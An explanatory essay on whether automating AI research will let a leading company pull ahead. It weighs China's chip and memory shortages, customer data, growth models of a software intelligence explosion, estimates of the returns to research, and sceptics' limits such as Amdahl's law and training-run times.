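A company doesn't have to fund its research from sales, though. Ho says research costs are the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable, which means investors are paying for some of the research. A company with few customers but a promising research team can also raise money, as the start-ups working on self-improving AI have done. Market share helps most when investors become cautious and companies have to rely on sales.

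Revenue also depends on research. In the spring of 2026 Todd estimated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Anthropic's better coding models are a likely reason for the difference, so its rise in market share may be evidence that research matters as well as customers.

Cheap models could weaken the link between research and revenue. Most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In July, Chinese open models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. If customers decide that last year's abilities are good enough, the leader will have to fund expensive research with sales from a smaller market.

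OpenRouter's ranking overstates how far this has gone, since most people who use Claude don't reach it through that marketplace. The ranking also counts tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and a million tokens from a cheap model bring in much less money than a million from an expensive one. Anthropic's revenue suggests that many customers still pay for better models. Chinese companies could win most of the world's routine AI work and still have less to spend on research.

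### China's shortage of chips

Money is not always enough to buy chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on its buildings in satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and worked out how much power the computers inside could use. They then combined this figure with estimates of Huawei's chip sales.

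The site is estimated to have about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The top of the range would be about 12%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

A leading American company could easily afford this much compute. Renting Nvidia's B300 chip cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to an index quoted by The Business Times, and a B300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s. At that price, renting the equivalent of Horinger for a year would cost about $2 billion, or 3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August.

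China lags the United States much further in chips than in buildings and power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

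One cause is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Chinese companies have partly got around the shortage by renting Nvidia chips abroad. Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to these chips through data centres outside China, which were vital to training its Kimi K3 model, according to Parekh. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for such access. Moonshot has scrapped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. The company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, people familiar with the company told Reuters.

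If each release is an equal step forward, doubling the interval halves Moonshot's speed. A leader that kept its old pace would then gain six months on Moonshot every year. The real effect could be smaller, because Moonshot might make each release a bigger step, find other chips or use its existing ones more efficiently. It also still has some access, because existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence.

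The shortage of chips also affects automated research. Ho thinks companies that can run more AI researchers could pull further ahead in capability even if the compute gap stays the same. Amodei's argument about the American lead is strongest in this case.

### Data from real use

Customers may also give an AI company material for its models to practise on that it can't get from its own research. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that models get good at what they practise, and that AI companies have little practice material for most jobs. The internet is full of advice on how to negotiate or run a business, but has few step-by-step records of people doing these things. Programming is an exception because the code people post online is the work itself.

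On this view, automated researchers working in a closed data centre would mostly improve their models' test scores. The argument draws on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. Reed cites SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark on which project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Graders may make even more mistakes in fields where success is harder to define.

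Reed argues that for many tasks the relevant data doesn't exist, so even models that could learn from less data would lack it. Simulations might provide it, but researchers would need experience of the real task to know whether a simulation was any good. Some of the information also exists only once customers have chosen between real products. Automated researchers might invent a model that learns on the job as quickly as a person, but Reed doubts they could tell which learning method was best without a wide range of real problems to test the methods on.

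That last answer is the weakest, because a company already has many kinds of problem in programming, mathematics and its own operations. A method that learned quickly on all of these might well do so elsewhere, just as a person can be good at learning new jobs without having practised every one.

If Reed is mostly right, market share matters a great deal in some fields. A company with thousands of law firms as customers could build a better legal model than a rival with faster research but no legal customers, if the firms let it learn from their work. Hospitals, factories and armies that hold useful data would have more bargaining power than they seem to realise. Distillation would not help a follower much where the leader's model lacked the right practice.

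But Reed makes an exception for coding, where he says Anthropic clearly benefits from being its own customer. Much of AI R&D is writing code and running experiments, which AI companies can observe without selling anything. His argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that faster AI research will quickly produce models that excel at everything than to doubt that it will produce models that are better at AI research. A company could use its research lead to build a model that is far ahead at programming and still need years of contact with customers to do well in other industries.

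### Value outside research

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes a related argument about the whole economy. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Epoch AI attributes about 0.2 percentage points of this to private R&D and a similar amount to public R&D, so R&D accounts for only about 20% of that growth. Half came from investment in equipment, buildings and other capital, and much of the rest came from things such as better management and learning on the job.

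The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on R&D labour. Epoch AI estimates that a 1% increase in all labour raises output by about 0.6%, around five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. AI that could do most ordinary jobs would therefore create far more value than AI that did only research. Epoch AI adds that many research jobs require physical work, coordination with other people and long projects, so AI that could do every research job could probably do most other jobs too.

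These figures are for R&D in general and may understate its value, as Epoch AI acknowledges. More importantly, they measure how much value AI creates and where, not which company leads. Even if 95% of AI's value came from office work, sales and manufacturing, and only 5% from research, customers in those industries might still choose the company with the best model, and that company might have the best model because of its research.

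One part of the argument does apply to competition. Most of the benefit of R&D goes to people other than those who pay for it, and Epoch AI expects this to make companies less willing to use their AI systems for research. If the benefits of AI companies' own R&D spread in the same way, the leader will bear much of the cost of automated research while its customers and rivals get a large share of the benefit.

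## The case that automated research will produce rapid gains

Automated research could matter a great deal if it makes AI progress several times faster, even if rivals and customers get much of the benefit. The main reason to expect such a speedup is a feedback loop in which better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, which then improve the software further. A company can use a better model almost at once, whereas better chips take years to design and make. Most versions of the argument therefore assume a fixed number of chips and focus on how much progress software alone could produce. A software intelligence explosion would occur if this loop compressed years of AI progress into months or less.

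### More researchers, harder problems

The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI has enough chips for running models to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produce about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. It would have to stop serving customers to run them all, but even a hundredth of that number would far exceed the few thousand researchers that frontier companies employ.

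This estimate assumes that a model as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. It might cost far more, a possibility Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson discuss in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If an AI system had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect the cost to fall soon afterwards, as the software improves.

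A growing workforce also has to solve harder problems, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. In a toy example from Eth and Davidson, this slows progress even though the workforce keeps doubling. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two of them need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months.

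If the next doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, so progress accelerates if the work needed for the next doubling grows by less than a factor of two, and slows if it grows by more.

### When the loop speeds up

Economists describe this balance with a model that Charles Jones developed in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Let *A* be the level of software, *R* the amount of research and *g* the growth rate of *A*. Then:

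g ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding research effort speeds up progress. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress, perhaps because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency would double the number of AI researchers. *R* would then rise in proportion to *A*, and *A* can take its place in the formula:

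g ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for growth to speed up as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.5, and each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by about 15% (a factor of 2^0.2). If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, then r is 0.8, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7% (a factor of 2^(−0.1)).

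These effects look small, but they accumulate. Say software is improving fourfold a year, as in Amodei's estimate for human-driven research, when AI takes over the work. The continuous growth rate is then ln 4, or about 1.39 a year. Because *g* is proportional to A^(λ−β), it grows at a rate of (λ−β) × g, which means that 1/g falls by λ−β every year. For growth to become ten times faster, 1/g has to fall by nine-tenths of its starting value:

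time to tenfold speed = 0.9 / ((λ−β) × ln 4) = 0.9 / (0.2 × ln 4) ≈ 3.2 years

With r at 0.8, growth instead slows from fourfold a year to twofold a year over about seven years.

In the accelerating case, 1/g reaches zero after 3.6 years, so the growth rate becomes infinite. It takes more than three years to reach ten times its starting value, then only about four months to become infinite. This is an artefact of treating research as a smooth flow in which every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next. In reality, experiments take time, researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, chips can run only so fast, and software can presumably get only so good on a given set of chips. The model might still describe the years before those limits matter, much as exponential growth can describe a population until it runs short of food.

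Replacing *R* with *A* also assumes that more researchers can substitute for better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, if so, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's early GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency (how much research a unit of compute produces on automated tasks) from capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do).

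The objection could weaken or strengthen the case for rapid gains. If extra copies of a mediocre researcher add little, making them cheaper to run won't speed up the feedback loop much. But software advances also make AI models smarter, and if one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, progress could speed up faster than the simple model predicts.

### Estimating the returns to research

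Researchers can estimate r from past progress. If software efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, and progress was fairly steady, r was about 1.5. However, the two quantities are hard to measure.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used published papers to gauge the growth of research effort and compared it with the estimated growth of software efficiency. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, but Chan and colleagues note that the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21 and is the only one entirely above 1. The 90% intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, respectively.

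The number of papers published is a rough measure of research effort. Companies don't publish everything they do, and language models have borrowed ideas from other fields, including computer vision, so a count can leave out work that helped or include work that didn't. Either mistake can push r up or down, depending on how fast the miscounted work was growing. The figures for software are just as rough, since they give only an average rate of improvement over a long period.

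A more serious worry is that compute grew rapidly throughout the period the estimates cover. Some software improvements, such as the transformer (the network design behind most language models), give large gains with a lot of compute but fairly small ones with little. If growing compute made such advances possible, the estimates include progress that researchers could not have made on a fixed stock of chips, and r would be lower in a software intelligence explosion.

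Other omissions have the opposite effect. Most estimates cover pretraining but leave out post-training and better tools for agents. They also measure how efficiently developers can train models, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently developers can run them. Nobody knows whether research yields similar returns for training and running models.

Forethought reports Epoch AI's central estimates of r in neighbouring fields: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems (a type of logic puzzle). An r above 1 seems more likely than not on these estimates, but they don't settle the matter, and they come from a period when the numbers of researchers and chips were both growing.

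### Tenfold speed in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use the estimates by Ho and Whitfill to work out how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. The group includes the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic.

Averaging the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The calculation assumes that training efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the effect of software alone. Each doubling makes growth 31% faster, so the next takes 76% as long. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

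The table compares this scenario with the cases worked out above, using the same continuous formula for all three.

| | Accelerating case | Slowing case | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ and β | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 1.40 and 1.01 |
| r | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| λ−β | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.39 |
| Starting growth in a year | 4-fold | 4-fold | 6.3-fold |
| Time to tenfold speed | 3.2 years | Never | 1.2 years |
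| Improvement in software by then | 100,000-fold | – | About 370-fold |

The formula gives 15 months for Chan and colleagues' scenario. They get 17 months because they assume growth speeds up only at the end of each doubling.

Their scenario is much faster than the accelerating case even though its r is lower. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress speeds up, but how soon it does so depends on the gap between them. That gap is almost twice as large in their scenario, which explains most of the difference in speed, and the faster start explains the rest.

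The large gap comes from an unusually high λ. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones's model normally assumes that doubling researchers at most doubles the speed. The historical data also constrain the ratio of λ to β much more tightly than either value alone. If r stayed at 1.39, reaching tenfold speed from the same start would take about 21 months with a λ of 1 and nearly three years with a λ of 0.6. So "about 1.5 years" is more precise than the evidence allows, even if the estimate of r is right.

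The scenario's timeline also starts only when AI does all the research. The length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled about every three months, and Chan and colleagues extend this trend as one indication of how soon that might happen. If the trend continues, AI could do research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. The scenario further assumes that r stays above 1 and that neither a shortage of compute for experiments nor a few hard-to-automate tasks holds research back.

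### Rapid gains without an explosion

Progress could be very fast even if it doesn't keep accelerating. The calculations above start at roughly today's speed, but full automation could quickly add an enormous workforce. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and guess that this workforce might shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

Suppose the first doubling takes one month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and progress gradually fizzles out. Software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year, compared with fourfold at today's rate. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Software could therefore improve dramatically in the first year whether r is above or below 1, provided that the initial speedup is real.

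Eth and Davidson's range for r includes values on both sides of the threshold. They start with the historical estimates and raise them by up to a factor of two for post-training and similar improvements, and perhaps by another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure. This gives a range of about 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 because the number of chips would no longer be growing. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely". The adjustments are the weakest part of the argument, because each is a judgement and is large enough to move r across the threshold.

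It is also unclear how much room there is for improvement. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think the limit on improvement lies just above the first systems that can automate research. Those systems will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses as a person grows up, which suggests that much better methods exist. That makes a 370-fold gain on the same chips more plausible, but the 100,000-fold gain in the accelerating case would require much more room for improvement.

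Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Their simulation, published by Forethought, varies its assumptions about the initial speed-up, the returns to research and the distance to the limits of efficiency. It keeps compute constant and attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so software alone would have to make about six years' worth of its usual progress in a year. The 60% depends heavily on the ranges they chose, and experts who expected a smaller initial speed-up would get a lower figure.

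### Chips, money and other research

A software explosion is the hardest kind to sustain because it has to work without any new chips. But AI could also design better chips, improve the factories that make them and earn money to pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of research sectors in which advances in one sector aid research in others. Better chips, for example, let software researchers run more AI systems, which can help design the next chips. In a second feedback loop, higher economic output pays for more research of every kind.

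Growth in this model becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no sector could do so alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. The model is no longer realistic at the point where growth becomes infinite, but growth would speed up well before then.

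The 5% figure suggests that progress could accelerate without AI taking over laboratories and factories. But the result depends on gains in one sector reaching the others quickly. A better chip design doesn't help until someone has made the chips, and a new factory can take years to build. Davidson and colleagues also find that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. But nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or for how long.

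Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* roughly estimates the chance of sustained acceleration from each feedback loop on its own at 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest to start, so the software loop matters most for competition over the next few years.

### How close today's AI is to the threshold

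The models so far mostly ask what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration while people and AI work together. They follow an improvement around the loop and multiply its effects at each step:

(software progress per unit of research) × (research gained from better AI) × (better AI gained from software progress) > 1

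Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. If the product of the terms is above 1, a 1% improvement in software leads, after one pass through the loop, to a further improvement of more than 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues set software progress per unit of research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. For the last term, they use the ECI, on which each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. How much research a company gains from each point is unknown, but it has to gain about 15% per point to pass the threshold.

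They estimate the actual gain by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding agents had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research depends on more than labour.

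This is evidence that self-sustaining acceleration did not begin with the first coding agents, but it is weaker evidence about the present, because the 9% is an average and the benefit of a better model has probably been rising. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, for example, the recent gain would be about 19% a point.

The threshold is uncertain too. Threefold yearly growth in software efficiency is a low estimate. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues review is tenfold, which would raise the first term to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so even the average gain would be enough. However, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, and software progress isn't, each unit of research is producing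 less and the threshold is higher. Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence" for the value of the middle term.

Like Reed, they think AI could get much better at AI research without improving as fast at other work. The acceleration could also be brief. Suppose two processes each use half of training compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. The acceleration would then end unless AI learned to improve the other process too. An elasticity above 1 measured during this period could still be a poor guide to the following year.

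### How short a round of improvement can get

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that feedback can produce growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. Most models of the loop exclude this possibility by assuming that the rate of improvement depends on some power of *A*.

| Improvement per unit of time | How *A* grows | Infinite in finite time? |
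|---|---|---|
| √A | As the square of time | No |
| A | Exponentially | No |
| A × log A | As an exponential of an exponential | No |
| A^1.2 (the accelerating case) | Ever faster towards a fixed date | Yes |

A growth rate of *A* × log *A* could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew, perhaps by building on the others' work. Growth would keep accelerating, but *A* would still be finite on any given date.

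The range of such formulas is narrow if improvement is continuous, but much wider if the calculation includes the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. In each round, a company has to find an improvement, train or modify an AI model and put it to work before that model can help with the next round. If every round takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number can happen before any given date, so growth cannot become infinite by then, however large each improvement is.

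Infinite growth therefore requires rounds that shrink towards zero fast enough. In an example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers need two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after, and so on. They would complete infinitely many doublings in four years. But the time needed to train models or make chips can't keep shrinking like that forever.

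Ord thinks the generation time would more likely fall towards some minimum. Progress would accelerate as machines replaced slower human work, then settle into much faster exponential growth, and finally level off as it neared a limit. Nobody knows the minimum, which is the weakest part of this picture. A change to the tools around a model might take seconds to test, a new pretraining method takes months, and a new chipmaking technology can take decades. Ord doesn't estimate how much progress the fast loops alone could produce.

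Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In their scenario, software efficiency doubles about every two weeks once progress is ten times as fast. If each round of training still took three months, software would have to improve a hundredfold during that round, without any help from the better models it would produce.

Eth and Davidson suggest two ways around this. If researchers make training 30 times as efficient, they could train a model with the equivalent of ten times as much compute in a third of the time. They could also improve existing models through post-training and better tools, which takes less time than training a new one. Either approach would shorten the rounds, but faster training leaves less of the gain for making models more capable, and post-training may eventually stop improving an old model.

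Even with a minimum generation time, the gains could be very large. Ord notes that if automation made research ten times faster and never accelerated it again, AI would advance as much each year as it would in a decade of human-only research.

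## The case that gains will be modest or fade

Most sceptics accept that AI will do much of the work of AI research, but doubt that progress will then become much faster or stay fast for long. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has argued this since early 2025 and has revised his view as agents improved.

### Lambert's brakes on an explosion

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario in which coding agents mature into research agents and AI progress goes from twice its normal speed to 100 times within a few years. Lambert (2025), in *State of play of AI progress*, called this very unlikely. He argued that such speeds would be possible only if slow coding and inefficient use of chips were all that held research back. In his experience, progress depends more on exploring data, building intuitions and launching large training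 runs on a hunch. While working on the open model Tülu 3, he and his colleagues found that a small set of artificial instruction-following examples also improved the model's mathematics. An agent working to raise the mathematics score would have had little reason to try those examples.

A reader who expects a software intelligence explosion replied under the essay that AI 2027 doesn't rely on coding alone. In the scenario, automating all the engineering makes research about five times as fast (the reader's own guess was three times). Larger speedups come later, from AI that is better than people at all of AI research, including the messy parts. The disagreement is then about how soon AI will have the research judgement this requires.

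By March 2026 agents were automating a good deal of engineering, and in *Lossy self-improvement* Lambert (2026) expected a year or more of rapid progress. But he thought friction would keep that progress from compounding. Agents are good at improving one measure, such as a model's loss, whereas a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. He thought that more than 90% of the difficulty of good post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, that each additional agent helps less than the one before, and that people would keep arguing over who gets the chips. He expected the trend to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

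Lambert has since accepted much more automation. In September, he wrote in *Where I stand on RSI* that designing and testing experiments could soon go ten times faster, though forming hypotheses and intuitions would not. In October, he wrote in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that it was reasonable to predict AI would automate pretraining research within two or three years, at least for network design and data selection in today's kind of model. His conclusion has changed much less. He expects automation mainly to sustain progress as it becomes more expensive. He says foundational breakthroughs that required imagination would change his mind, but this is a demanding test because many ordinary improvements could speed up progress without such a breakthrough.

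### No speed-up, a lasting one or a burst

Sceptics often treat three different outcomes as one. Automation might leave the pace of progress unchanged because it only makes up for rising costs. It might permanently speed up progress, but only by a limited amount. Or it might produce a burst of progress that ends once AI has made the improvements within reach.

The table uses invented numbers to compare the lasting speed-up with the burst. It measures total progress in years of work at the old speed. The lasting speed-up doubles the old pace. The burst quadruples it for a year, after which progress drops to half its old speed.

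| Years elapsed | No acceleration | Lasting speed-up | Burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 14 | 7 |

The burst is ahead for the first two years, so very fast early progress doesn't show that the speed-up will last. By year seven, the burst has produced no more than research at the old speed would have. This resembles Ball's bleakest case, in which automated researchers make the same discoveries people would have made, only sooner.

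A burst would also widen a leader's advantage and then leave it smaller than before. If a rival followed the same path six months behind, the leader's advantage would grow from six months' worth of progress to two years' worth after a year, then shrink to three months' worth six months later. The leader would have about a year to turn its advantage into something more durable, such as customers or chips.

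In 2025 Lambert predicted no obvious acceleration. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed makes that prediction harder to defend. Salvaggio (2026) writes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, and that Anthropic, which commissioned METR's report, redacted the most useful evidence. But if the estimate is roughly right, at least one company has already sped up, and sceptics have to argue that the speed-up will stay small or end.

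### Ball's range of 480% to 4,000%

In Hyperdimensional, Ball gives three scenarios for how large the speed-up might be, with automation raising yearly efficiency gains from 400% to either 480%, 800% or 4,000%.

Ball uses "400%" and "4 times" interchangeably, although an increase of 400% makes something five times as large. Amodei's compute multiplier is about four, so in the table 400% means 4 times, 4,000% means 40 times, and so on.

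| Ball's figure | Yearly multiplier | Doublings a year | Time to become 4 times as efficient | Speed compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400% (people alone) | 4 | 2 | 12 months | 1 |
| 480% | 4.8 | 2.3 | 10.6 months | 1.1 |
| 800% | 8 | 3 | 8 months | 1.5 |
| 4,000% | 40 | 5.3 | 4.5 months | 2.7 |

Efficiency gains multiply, so counting doublings is a better way to compare speeds. By this measure, Ball's 4,000% case, his highest and one he considers unlikely, is only 2.7 times as fast as human research. This is much slower than the tenfold speed that Chan and colleagues calculate. At that speed, a company would make ten years of fourfold gains in one year, a total improvement of about a million times.

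### Ideas get harder to find

One reason to expect Ball's lower figures is that researchers in many fields have needed more and more effort to keep up the same pace. Chan and colleagues cite computer hardware, agriculture and drug development as examples, drawing on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). The paper's best-known case is Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

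Lambert makes a similar argument using what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake: the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. In support, Lambert quotes a finding that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. But patents are a poor measure of progress, since a patent on the transistor counts the same as one on a minor improvement to a mousetrap.

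Moore's law is much better evidence, but it doesn't show that automated research would slow down. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times. That puts r, the returns to research effort, at around five. If every doubling of chip density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated enormously. The comparison is too favourable to AI, because Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by spending, which also pays for equipment. Chan and colleagues note that r would be lower if only labour grew, as it would in a software intelligence explosion.

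An automated workforce could also grow much faster than a human one. According to Chan and colleagues, the current pace of efficiency gains would be enough to expand it 100-fold within months or years, while the American research population took seven decades to grow that much. The sceptical case therefore holds only if ideas become harder to find at an unusually fast rate.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If Naam is measuring the same thing as Cunningham and colleagues, a 1% improvement in software now leads to a further improvement of 0.1–0.2%, then to successively smaller ones, for a total of 1.11–1.25%. Feedback would therefore add at most a quarter to the initial gain. The rough figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that the first pass adds about 0.56%, for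 a total of about 2.3%, so feedback would more than double the initial gain. On both estimates, the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration.

Both estimates are uncertain, and Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, whom Lambert interviewed for *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, doesn't think the figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic are strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration is imminent. He was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on the company's coding agent was doubling every month. But that growth might partly reflect researchers switching from ChatGPT, whose use the figures may not count.

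Gains could also fade because some kinds of improvement run out. Lambert expects agents to cut the cost of running models to near the minimum that current chips allow, and thinks the easy savings will be captured within a few years. Designing chips and models together could then bring much larger savings, but more slowly. A burst of software progress could therefore end, and better chips could speed progress up again years later, which fits the argument of Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*.

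### The work that AI doesn't do

Work that people still do also limits the total speed-up. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, Amdahl's law gives:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
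| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Speeding up 90% of the work tenfold makes the whole process only 5.3 times as fast. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's R&D work with only high-level supervision. If AI did that 26% instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would be 1.35 times as fast. In practice AI takes time to do its share and also helps people with theirs, so the real figure could be lower or higher.

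The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects some human work to remain even if AI can do every task. People can hand a task to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it, but the work between tasks is essential and hard to formalise. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release software moderately faster, but it isn't clear how much their users benefit. AI companies may gain more than this comparison suggests, because they can directly measure whether a change makes training cheaper, while a software company may wait months to learn whether customers like a new feature.

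Lambert applies Amdahl's law to the number of agents. One researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. AI could assign the tasks instead, but Lambert thinks it will soon meet the same limit. Agents that run on similar models also tend to try similar solutions, so a thousand of them might explore far fewer than a thousand ideas.

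The formula holds AI's share of the work constant, but Anthropic's estimate of that share rose from 1% to 26% in five months. Each time the remaining human share halves, the maximum speed-up doubles. Companies can also change how they work, perhaps by running ten times as many experiments and having people review only the most promising, or by no longer reviewing some of the work. Narayanan would regret the second choice because he thinks people need to stay involved to keep control, but competition may push companies towards it.

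A tenfold limit isn't modest. For the total speed-up to stay below twofold, people would have to keep doing at least half the work at their old pace. Amdahl's law is a good argument against unlimited acceleration but a much weaker one against rapid gains.

### Training runs that take months

If a company spends three months preparing for each three-month training run, and AI eliminates the preparation, new models will appear only twice as often. The company can improve its existing model through post-training in the meantime.

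Post-training also has limits. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) interviewed John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, along with Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, two smaller AI companies. Zhang Yaqi describes the discussion in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"). O'Neill gave the example of Cursor, a coding company that tests a new version of its Composer model every five hours and releases it if it has improved. But after hundreds of small updates, a model can start to lose general abilities it learned earlier. Reinforcement learning does less of this damage because it changes the weights very little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge.

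Millidge said that the gains from training the same base model eventually level off, so companies still have to pretrain new ones. All three still expected the time between releases to fall from three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour. If they are right, long training runs will only delay faster progress. If the gains from post-training run out before then, progress will come in short bursts, with long waits for the next base model.

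### The supply of human-written data

Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues say the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for AI that is better than they are.

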